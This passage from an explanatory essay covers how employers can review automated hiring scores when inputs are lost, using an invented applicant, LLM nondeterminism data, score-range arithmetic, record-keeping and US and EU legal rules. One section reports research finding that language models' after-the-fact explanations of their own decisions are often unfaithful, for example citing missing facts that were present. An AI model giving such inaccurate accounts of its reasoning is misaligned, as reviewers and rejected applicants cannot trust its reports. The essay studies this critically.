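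To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were the same. The change slowed the software, and in a separate speed test a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer could therefore offer repeatable scores if customers were willing to wait longer for them.

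Other measurements at temperature zero vary by model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A changed word in an essay matters less than a changed score, so the results of Morla and colleagues are more relevant to hiring. They submitted the same profiles repeatedly and recorded only the decision and the score. Three hosted models from Anthropic, whose temperature they couldn't set, gave the same score again 56, 45 and 35 percent of the time. The average movement was 1.8, 2.3 and 3.5 points respectively, compared with the three points by which Dana missed her interview. The 3.5-point average combines hiring scores out of 100 with five-point scales for loans and patients, so the movement in hiring alone was probably larger.

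The researchers also ran Llama on their own hardware, where they could set the sampling temperature, and used it to score the same job applicants twice at each of six temperatures.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score both times | 98% | 74% | 64% | 41% | 38% | 27% |

For this model, randomness caused far more variation than rounding did. An employer that can choose a temperature of zero should probably do so, but not every model allows it. *Wrong and More Confident*, which tested language models on an economics exam, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's interface rejected the setting for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek's interface accepted the setting but ignored it.

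The variation matters most near a cutoff. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times each. The average mark hardly changed between runs, and 49 percent of students got the same total every time. The 23 students (5.3 percent) who passed in some runs and failed in others had an average mark of 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. Exam marking is only an analogy for hiring, but applicants who appeal because they narrowly missed an interview are in the same position as those 23 students.

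A developer may quote a high reliability figure that is little help in judging one person's score. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports that the most consistent of its three models had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 for scores averaged over several runs. Yet any two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only about 72 percent of the time.

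Some tools score much more consistently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that several inexpensive models scored essays almost identically each time at a temperature of zero, with reliabilities between 0.90 and 1.00. But on three of four sets of essays, even the best model made errors larger than the typical gap between two trained human raters. If a re-run gives Dana 71 again, that is good evidence that the tool is consistent, but not that she deserved the score.

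If a tool's score for the same application varies between runs, a reviewer can run it twenty times. Suppose Dana scores between 68 and 76 and reaches 74 in six of the runs. The reviewer still wouldn't know which random numbers or batch produced the original 71, but would know that chance could have decided the outcome, which is arguably more useful.

### What the surviving inputs can settle

The tool that scored Dana is a weighted sum with no randomness, and her case shows how much a reviewer can work out from incomplete records. In this version of her case, the data company that supplied her predicted tenure has overwritten the value, and the employer kept neither that value nor her total of 71. The employer still has her other three values, the weights, the cutoff of 74 and a note that she was not invited.

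The three surviving values contribute 32 + 18 + 15 = 65 points. The missing value, predicted tenure, runs from 0 to 100 and has a weight of 0.1, so it added between 0 and 10 points. Her score was between 65 and 75, and she reached the cutoff only if her predicted tenure value was 90 or more.

The data company's current value for Dana is 95. Re-running the tool with that value gives 65 + 9.5 = 74.5, which would get her an interview. But the company may have learned something new about her or changed its method since the rejection, so the re-run doesn't show what the tool calculated then. For the same reason, if the current value were 40, the employer could not use the resulting score of 69 to prove that the original rejection was correct.

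Dana's case remains unresolved because the range from 65 to 75 includes the cutoff. Other applicants with the same missing value could get a definite answer if their ranges fell entirely above or below the cutoff.

| Applicant | Points from surviving values | Possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 65 | 65 to 75 | Uncertain |
| An applicant with a weaker CV | 60 | 60 to 70 | Below the cutoff whatever the missing value was |
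| A rejected applicant with a stronger CV | 76 | 76 to 86 | Above the cutoff, so the rejection was an error |

With this tool, anyone whose surviving values add up to less than 64 must have missed the cutoff, and anyone with at least 74 must have reached it. In both cases, the reviewer can settle the part of the appeal that concerns the score without recovering the lost data.

A correction can also move someone out of the uncertain zone. If Dana proves that her experience value should have been 80, her range becomes 71 to 81, and she needs a predicted tenure of only 30 to reach 74. If the value should have been 90, she reaches 74 even with a predicted tenure of zero.

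The method helps less when the missing value has a larger weight. If the employer had lost Dana's skills match instead, the other three values would add up to 39, and her score could have been anything from 39 to 79. Partial records can narrow a wide range. Suppose the developer kept a summary showing that no applicant in the pool had a predicted tenure above 85. Dana's score was then at most 73.5, so she missed the cutoff.

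If the total of 71 had survived, the reviewer could work out the missing input, since (71 − 65) ÷ 0.1 = 60. But this assumes that the software calculated the total correctly, so the reviewer couldn't use it to check the calculation, except to catch an impossible result. A recorded total of 80, for instance, would imply an impossible predicted tenure of 150.

With a complex model, the reviewer can't calculate the range of possible scores directly from the weights, but can run a working copy of the model with many different values in place of the missing one. If Dana fails every time, the missing value almost certainly didn't change the outcome. A reviewer with neither the weights nor a working copy can't calculate a range.

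### Explanations made after the fact

When details of a decision are lost, developers sometimes offer an explanation generated afterward. Feature attributions divide a score among the inputs, and counterfactuals describe a change that would have altered the result. A language model can also generate a written explanation. Attributions and counterfactuals require both the inputs and a working model, so they can't make up for the loss of either.

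In Dana's case, an attribution might compare each of her values with the average applicant's. If the average predicted tenure was 70, her original value of 60 lowered her score by one point. The same method applied to today's value of 95 would give an increase of 2.5 points, so Dana would be told that predicted tenure had helped her when it had hurt her.

A counterfactual computed from today's data would also be wrong. She needed an experience value of 70 to reach the cutoff with the original data, but would need only about 58 with today's. Since she had 60, the explanation would imply that she had never been rejected.

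Attributions have weaknesses even when nothing needed to calculate them is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. It explains much of the disagreement by the fact that the methods calculate different quantities, so an employer should at least say which quantity it reports.

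Correlated inputs make rankings less trustworthy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once, and that equally good models can yield different explanations. Experience and predicted tenure are probably correlated, since both depend on employment history. If the developer retrained the model after Dana's rejection, the new version might give nearly the same scores while its explanation attributed her rejection to a different input.

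Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, also feed the model altered versions of a person's data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that these versions can describe rare or impossible people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. An explanation might then depend on how the model treats applicants who don't exist. The paper also warns that an explanation can stay the same from one test to the next and still be wrong.

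A language model has no record of how it arrived at Dana's 71 unless its earlier working is in the prompt. When asked why it gave that score, it writes a new text. Asking may still be the most tempting option, because the answer will be fluent and specific. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which reflects what caused the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test for faithfulness that adds something to the input that changes the answer, such as a misleading hint, and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

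Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried a more direct test. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. A model chose one answer and said what a rejected answer's profile lacked, such as a date of death. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. Where the fact was absent, Rastogi added it and asked the model to choose again. In one set of tests, this changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but two other sets showed no significant difference. The stated reasons therefore seem to matter sometimes, but a reviewer can't rely on one in a particular case.

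Larger models may be better at explaining their own decisions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text slightly so that their own classification of it would change. Larger models were much more likely to suggest an edit that worked. All ten came from two older families, so current models may be even better, but the advice to test a model's explanations before trusting them still applies.

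Reasons the model wrote when it made the decision are more valuable than reasons it writes later, even if they don't reflect how it reached the score. If the stored text lists only one job for Dana and her CV lists three, the reviewer can spot the two missing jobs without knowing how much weight the model gave them.

### The smallest useful record

An employer doesn't have to save everything. For each application, a reviewer needs:

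- the values that went into the calculation, with their sources and dates, and the application itself
- the exact versions of the model and parser, with the weights or prompt, the temperature and any other settings
- the cutoff and the pool's scores without names, plus the groupings and order if the tool compared applicants with each other
- the output, including any breakdown or written reasons, and a separate note of anything a person changed.

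Roy and colleagues give a good reason to record human changes separately from the model's output. A recruiter who waives a requirement and a model that marks an applicant as meeting it can produce the same result, so without separate records a reviewer can't tell an authorised exception from an error. They add that nobody has yet tested whether such records help reviewers catch mistakes.

The developer also has to keep one working copy of each version of the tool. A customer using a hosted language model can't keep such a copy, and even the developer may not be able to reproduce an answer exactly. In that case, the saved output matters more than the ability to re-run the model. Morla and colleagues couldn't get the hosted models to repeat their decisions, but the team saved the original decisions, so anyone can recalculate the published statistics from them.

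Storage costs little. If the record takes 5 kilobytes per person and a CV takes 200, 10,000 applications need about 2 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs four cents a month. Interview videos of 100 megabytes each would bring the total to about a terabyte, or $20 a month. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 16 gigabytes, and the developer needs only one copy per version. Maintaining the old software and hardware needed to run the model is likely to cost more than the storage.

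Employers can save space by keeping a hash instead of the whole file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Morla and colleagues attached a 16-character hash to each profile so that others could check the text was unchanged. If Dana's employer had kept a hash of her CV, it could confirm that the file she sends with her appeal is the one the software read. But a hash can't restore a lost file, so it can't replace inputs that only the employer or the data company had.

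Privacy is the more serious problem with keeping these records. Most of them describe people the employer turned down, who may not want the employer to keep a guess about how soon they would quit. Someone could steal the records, and the employer could be tempted to use them for something else, such as screening the same people when they apply again.

The employer can repeat Dana's calculation using her four values, the tool's version and a list of 400 scores without names, which together reveal far less about anyone than 400 interview recordings do. The recordings are useful mainly for checking the software's measurements, so the employer could delete them once the time for appeals has passed and any legal retention period has ended. Until then, it could restrict access to the people who handle appeals and corrections, and exclude recruiters.

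## What the employer owes when the score cannot be reconstructed

When the employer has lost Dana's predicted tenure and her total, nobody can tell whether her score, somewhere between 65 and 75, reached the cutoff of 74. The employer still has to answer her appeal, so it needs a default rule for cases where the score cannot be reconstructed. There are at least five possible rules.

### Five default rules

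| Default rule | Result for Dana | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stands | No interview | The employer |
| A human decides afresh | An interview if the reviewer thinks her application deserves one | Good applicants whom the tool misjudged |
| The employer ignores whatever nobody can verify | Depends on how her other values compare with everyone else's | Applicants whose missing value was low |
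| The law presumes that the employer was wrong | An interview | Applicants near the cutoff, or all of them |
| The employer pays compensation | Perhaps $100 and no interview | Mostly the employer |

Whoever challenges a decision usually has to show what is wrong with it, which is fair when both sides can get the evidence. Dana never saw her predicted tenure and had no say in whether anyone saved it, so letting the decision stand under this rule would make her suffer for her employer's poor record-keeping.

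Courts often start again when they lose a record that matters. If part of a trial transcript goes missing, the parties first try to reconstruct it from notes and memory. If they can't, and the gap affects the appeal, the appeal court can order a new trial. Federal courts also send Social Security claims back for a new hearing when the agency has lost the file or the hearing recording is inaudible. In Dana's case, a reviewer would read her CV and test answers, and might still decide not to interview her. This takes twenty minutes, or two hours and twenty minutes if the reviewer also reads six applications from around the cutoff for comparison.

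The employer could instead keep using the tool and ignore only the parts of the score that nobody can verify. Without predicted tenure, Dana has 65 of a possible 90 points, or 72.2 out of 100. The old cutoff of 74 included everyone's predicted tenure, so the employer would have to rescale all 400 scores to find a new one. Dana would get an interview if the fortieth applicant then had 72, but not if the fortieth had 73. When nobody can verify any part of the score, ignoring it leaves no grounds for the rejection, and somebody has to make a fresh decision.

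A presumption against the employer can be weak or strong. The weak version fills each gap in the applicant's favour. Dana's predicted tenure becomes 100, her score becomes 75, and she gets an interview. An applicant with 60 points from the surviving values still fails, because the total can't exceed 70. The strong version reverses any decision that the employer can't reconstruct. If the employer kept nothing about anyone, all 360 rejected applicants could claim an interview, including those with no chance of getting the job. The strong version would lead employers to keep much better records, but it is a poor way to choose whom to interview.

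An employer that pays compensation does not have to reopen its choice. On the earlier assumptions, Dana lost about $1,000 if she should have had an interview. If every predicted tenure from 0 to 100 was equally likely, she had roughly a 10 percent chance of reaching the 90 she needed, so her expected loss was $100. Ten such payments would cost $1,000. An employer that filled one such vacancy a year would still save money by buying the tool that stores nothing, which was $2,000 cheaper.

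A fresh decision is the best general rule, because it is the only one under which someone considers whether Dana can do the job. The weak presumption is a sensible addition when the employer is to blame for the gap. Compensation works better as a fallback once the job is gone, which is roughly its role in the EU's Platform Work Directive.

### Uncorrectable and unexplainable tools in Colorado

Colorado's 2026 law does not address lost inputs, but its definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to know the categories of inputs and the principal factors, not the input values. An employer that has lost all four of Dana's values but still has her CV and the developer's documentation therefore can't claim that the loss makes the statutory review impossible, though it can still argue that the review isn't commercially reasonable.

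The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules came closer to stating a default rule. The reviewer would first have decided which type of review could change the outcome. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, the review could have included correcting it and repeating the decision. If the tool had considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have looked at new evidence from the applicant instead.

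Two of the draft's examples mark the limits of the duty to look at evidence. In the first, the reliable tenant gets a fresh decision if an audit finds a fault in the tool that the landlord can't correct. In the second, a shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card. An audit confirms that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, so the reviewer can uphold the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

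Dana's case falls between the two. With her predicted tenure missing, an audit can't establish whether the software calculated her score correctly. The draft doesn't cover this situation, but the credit card example depends on a finding that the tool worked, and her employer can't make that finding. It makes more sense to treat her like the tenant and give her a fresh decision. (The credit card example is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence and makes no exception for tools that worked.)

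The draft also included a presumption against the employer, limited to facts. If the employer didn't get a piece of data from the applicant and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it is wrong is enough. The Department took this from existing rules under the state's privacy law. Suppose a data company's record shows that Dana held five jobs in four years. If she says she held two and the employer has no supporting documents, it has to accept two. Predictions are still exempt, so the employer's file would contain the corrected number of jobs beside a tenure prediction based on the old one until somebody reviewed the decision.

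The draft's provision on unexplainable tools puts an employer in breach of its notice duty and also requires the employer to state the principal reasons for the outcome accurately. An employer can do this with incomplete records. Dana fell 12 points short of the maximum for experience, 8 short for skills and 5 short for the test. The value for predicted tenure is missing, but it can't have lowered her score by more than 10 points. Measured against a perfect score, experience was therefore her biggest shortfall whatever the missing value was. The employer could truthfully tell her this, which it couldn't have done if it had kept none of her values.

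The statute requires an employer to supply further details about the tool, such as its version number and data sources, only to the extent that the developer has provided them. The employer must describe the decision and the tool's role even if the developer won't cooperate. But it might satisfy the statute alone by writing that software ranked the applicants and that it interviewed the top forty. In the comment published by Contestability, Thornhill distinguishes the factors that generated an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. This notice would give Dana only the institution's reasons, which would be little use to her in trying to find two missing jobs.

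The October draft also presumed that an employer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on the employer's behalf. Crenshaw asked the Department to remove this presumption because employers may have no information about a vendor's own suppliers. That is true of many contracts, but employers can ask about sources before they sign.

Staney's account of the adopted rules includes neither the fallback to a fresh decision nor the provision on unexplainable tools. The Department had moved human review to a different rule by October, so an employer should check Rules 7 and 8 of the adopted text before relying on the August wording. Losing the fallback would change little, because the statute still requires reviewers to consider the available primary evidence. It would matter more if the provision on unexplainable tools were gone, because the statute alone may allow an uninformative notice.

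### Teachers who could not check their scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered what a public employer owes employees who can't verify the scores it uses against them. The software, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students with average progress across Texas and converted the difference into one of five ratings. The district made the ratings part of its appraisals, and in 2012 it set a goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. Several teachers and their union sued in 2014.

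The teachers lost most of their constitutional claims before trial. The court held that the district had a rational basis for using EVAAS even if the system measured teaching badly, and it rejected a claim of unequal treatment. Their claim to a fair procedure survived. Under earlier rulings, a public school must tell a teacher facing dismissal the reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. A score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and the teachers had neither the data nor the formula needed to check.

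The court relied partly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). The agency had dismissed air traffic controllers for drug use on the basis of laboratory tests, and the laboratory had destroyed the urine samples. The appeal court held that the controllers had not received due process because they couldn't have the samples retested. The case compares well with a tool that discards its inputs, because the laboratory's report still existed, as Dana's score of 71 might, but the controllers had nothing to challenge it with.

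The Houston court did not order SAS, the software's developer, to reveal its trade secrets. It reasoned that if a public body can't reconcile a secret algorithm with due process, the remedy is to end the policy of using it for employment decisions. An employer that blames the developer's secrecy may therefore have to make those decisions some other way.

The ruling allowed the teachers to take their claim to trial, but the district settled first, in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss a teacher on the basis of value-added scores while that teacher's score remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 towards legal costs. The district had in effect accepted the third default rule. It could still dismiss a teacher on other evidence, such as classroom observations.

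Dana couldn't bring the same claim, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds government bodies, not private employers. She would probably fail even against a public employer, because an applicant usually lacks the legally protected interest that the Houston teachers had in jobs they already held. A legislature could still extend the court's reasoning to private employers, since their employees have the same difficulty finding a mistake in a secret score.

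A year earlier, a New York judge had annulled one teacher's score in *Lederman v. King* (2016). The state had given Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, Long Island, 14 points out of 20 for her students' progress in 2012–13. The following year it gave her 1 out of 20, a score rated "ineffective", although her students' test results were similar. She challenged the second score with statements from academics who criticised the model.

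The judge found the score and rating arbitrary and capricious, a standard that is hard for a challenger to meet. The state had not explained the score's fall from 14 to 1. The judge also accepted that the model could disadvantage teachers whose students already did very well, that small classes distorted the results, and that the state had set in advance roughly what share of teachers would receive each rating. He did not rule on the evaluation system as a whole, partly because the state had since changed it.

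New York could presumably have repeated the calculation and got 1 again. *Lederman* therefore supports a different point from *Houston*: an employer may need to justify a score as well as reconstruct it. If Dana had scored 84 in January and 71 in June with the same CV, perfect records of both calculations would show her how the score fell, but she would still want to know what the difference had to do with her. *Lederman* doesn't bind private employers either, and the teacher who brought the case needed expert evidence that few rejected applicants could afford.

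### Unverifiable information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a default rule for information that can't be verified. It covers consumer reporting agencies, including private companies such as credit bureaus and background-check firms. If someone disputes an item in their file, the agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during those 30 days. The agency must promptly delete or modify the item if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the agency can't verify it.

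The agency thus bears the risk of missing evidence, even if the disputed item was true. This is reasonable because the agency chose to collect the information and profits from selling it. The agency can restore the item later only if whoever supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must tell the person within five business days of doing so.

An employer must also give an applicant a copy of a consumer report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them even partly because of it. This would help Dana more than an appeal, because she might correct a mistake while interviews were still under way. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft covers the overlap between these federal duties and its own rules. In one example, a tool uses a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer can adapt the federal notices it sends the other 77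 instead of sending them a second set.

Deletion works best against false information that harms an applicant. Suppose a file wrongly shows that Dana's last employer dismissed her, and that employer has closed. The agency can't verify the dismissal, so it has to delete it. Deletion doesn't help if the file instead leaves out two of her jobs and nobody can confirm them. The Act doesn't require the employer to reconsider a rejection after the agency has changed the file. And an agency generally doesn't have to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks to see their file, so it might not have to show Dana her predicted tenure.

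In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action in a California state court against Eightfold, a company whose software ranks applicants for large employers. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and scores their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and its scores consumer reports, so applicants should be able to see and dispute them. Eightfold denies collecting data this way and says it uses data that candidates submit and employers provide.

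It is difficult to say when a company that supplies hiring software also supplies consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a federal appeal court held that Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, did not become a consumer reporting agency by licensing software to lenders, because the lenders were the ones using it to assess borrowers. A hiring tool that processes only the employer's own application forms looks similar, but one that adds its own information about the applicant and sells the result looks more like a background check. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in October 2024 that the Act could cover algorithmic scores sold to employers, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

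Kistler and Bhaumik still have to prove the allegations in their complaint. An applicant who wants to use the same argument should first check the court's docket for a ruling on whether the Act covers Eightfold. A ruling for the plaintiffs would give applicants a right to dispute the facts behind many third-party scores. Dana's employer might then have to deal with both the data company that supplied her predicted tenure and the developer that turned it into a score.

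### How long employers must keep the data

Retention laws determine how often anybody needs a default rule. They differ in what the employer must keep as well as for how long.

| Rule | What the employer must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule, 29 CFR 1602.14 | Hiring and personnel records it has made or kept | One year, or until a discrimination charge is resolved |
| California's civil-rights rules | Hiring records, including the data a tool used and produced | Four years |
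| EU AI Act, for hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |

The federal rule covers private employers with at least 15 employees. The one-year retention period starts when the record is made or when the decision it concerns is made, whichever is later. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. If the charge comes from a rejected applicant, these include the application forms and test papers of other candidates for the same job. These records could contain much of what a reviewer needs to check a ranking.

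The rule is weak because it covers only records "made or kept". It bars an employer from throwing records away but doesn't require it to create any. If the parser calculated Dana's experience value, passed it to the model and never saved it, the employer could argue that it made no record. Dana could reply that the software made one and deleted it within a second. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, wrote the rule with paper files in mind, and either side could win this argument.

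California largely avoids the problem because, since October 2025, its Civil Rights Council has required employers with at least five employees to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The term covers data that the tool used or produced, and data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. Dana's four values and her total plainly fall within it. These rules are separate from the state's privacy regulations on opt-outs and appeals, so an employer has to keep the data even if it owes nobody an appeal.

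Since 2023, Colorado's anti-discrimination law has required employers to keep applications and other hiring records for at least five years. The 2026 law on automated decisions sets a three-year period but defers to longer periods in other laws. Dana's employer should therefore still have her CV in 2031, even if it has none of the values the software extracted from it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act explicitly requires input data only in the logs of certain biometric identification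 systems. A hiring tool's log might therefore record that it scored an applicant at 10:42 with version 3.1 and omit every value that went into the score. An applicant who discovers a problem after six months may also find that the log has been deleted.

A long retention period does little to help an appeal if the developer holds the data and the employer has no contractual right to them. Before buying a tool, an employer should agree with the developer on who keeps the inputs, for how long, and how quickly the developer will hand them over during an appeal.

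### When lost records count against the employer

If Dana sued for discrimination, a court might draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the employer's case. Since 2015, this inference has been difficult to obtain in federal court for electronic data. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if the employer should have preserved the data for litigation, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the data cannot be replaced. The court can then order measures to make up for the harm to Dana, but it can tell a jury to presume that the data were unfavourable only if the employer intended to deprive her of their use in the lawsuit.

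The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the data was lost. Suppose Dana's employer rejects her on 4 January and the data company overwrites her predicted tenure on 1 February, as it does every month. If she first complains on 3 February, she will probably get no inference, because nobody was expecting a lawsuit when the value disappeared. If she complains of race discrimination on 20 January and an HR manager then asks the developer to delete her inputs, a court could easily infer intent. The hardest case is an employer that receives her complaint and forgets to stop the monthly update, which is careless but not enough for the presumption.

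An older ruling is more generous to employees. In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Co.* (1987), an employer had destroyed records that a federal rule then required it to keep for six months. The federal appeal court that covers Colorado held that the employee was entitled to a presumption that the records would have helped her. It is doubtful how far this ruling still applies to electronic data. The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment noted that a separate duty to keep records doesn't necessarily mean they must be preserved for a lawsuit. *Hicks* remains more useful for paper records, such as an interviewer's handwritten notes.

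State courts follow their own rules. In *Aloi v. Union Pacific Railroad Corp.* (2006), the Colorado Supreme Court upheld an adverse inference against a railway that had destroyed inspection records after learning of an injured worker's claim. The court said the inference served partly to punish the destruction and partly to put the worker in the position they would have been in with the evidence. If the Attorney General sued an employer in a Colorado court for refusing a review, the judge could allow the same inference.

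An inference substitutes for missing evidence but doesn't decide the whole case. Even if a jury presumed the missing data were bad for the employer, Dana would still have to show that race, sex or another protected characteristic explained the rejection. If the software simply missed two of her jobs, she has no discrimination claim, even with the inference.

Losing the data can also damage an employer's defence even if no court draws an adverse inference. The US Supreme Court explained in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that once an applicant has made a basic case of intentional discrimination, the employer must give a legitimate reason clear and specific enough for her to contest. "She ranked below fortieth" is a specific reason if the employer has the ranking, and it is much stronger than "the software didn't recommend her" from an employer that can't say what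 the software considered. Employers therefore have a reason to keep inputs regardless of any appeal law.

### Applicants who do not appeal

A fresh decision can disadvantage other applicants, because a human would judge Dana by a different standard from the one the software applied to 400 applicants. Suppose Omar, another invented applicant, scored 73 and didn't appeal. If a reviewer likes Dana's CV and invites her, she gets an interview ahead of Omar, even though he outscored her. People who appeal are also likely to be more confident and better informed about their rights, and neither quality makes them better at the job.

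Some of this unfairness comes with any right of appeal. Employers don't usually refuse to correct one person's pay because a colleague whose pay has the same mistake hasn't complained. Omar had the same right to appeal as Dana, assuming the employer told him about it clearly. Leaving both rejected would treat them equally, but it wouldn't help Omar.

The people already invited lose very little if the employer adds Dana to the list. If all the interviewees are equally qualified, going from forty to forty-one lowers each person's chance of getting the job from 2.5 percent to about 2.4 percent. Taking an invitation away from the fortieth applicant would be much harder to justify, because that person did nothing wrong and may have arranged time off to attend.

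The objection is more serious when appeals show that the tool has made many mistakes. Suppose ten people appeal and two get interviews. If the other 350 rejected applicants had equally good cases, another 70 deserved interviews. The true number is probably lower, since people with good cases have more reason to appeal, but the employer can't know how much lower without checking. It could have someone read 20 of the 350 applications, chosen at random, which would take six hours and forty minutes. If several of those applicants clearly deserved an interview, the employer should stop relying on the ranking and reconsider everyone near the cutoff.

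An employer that discards a whole set of scores should record its reasons at the time. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had scored well enough to be promoted. The city feared a lawsuit over the exam, but the Court required strong evidence that the city would have lost. An employer that discards scores because nobody can verify them has a different and much safer reason, provided it discards the score of every applicant with the same defect, whatever their race and whether or not they appealed.
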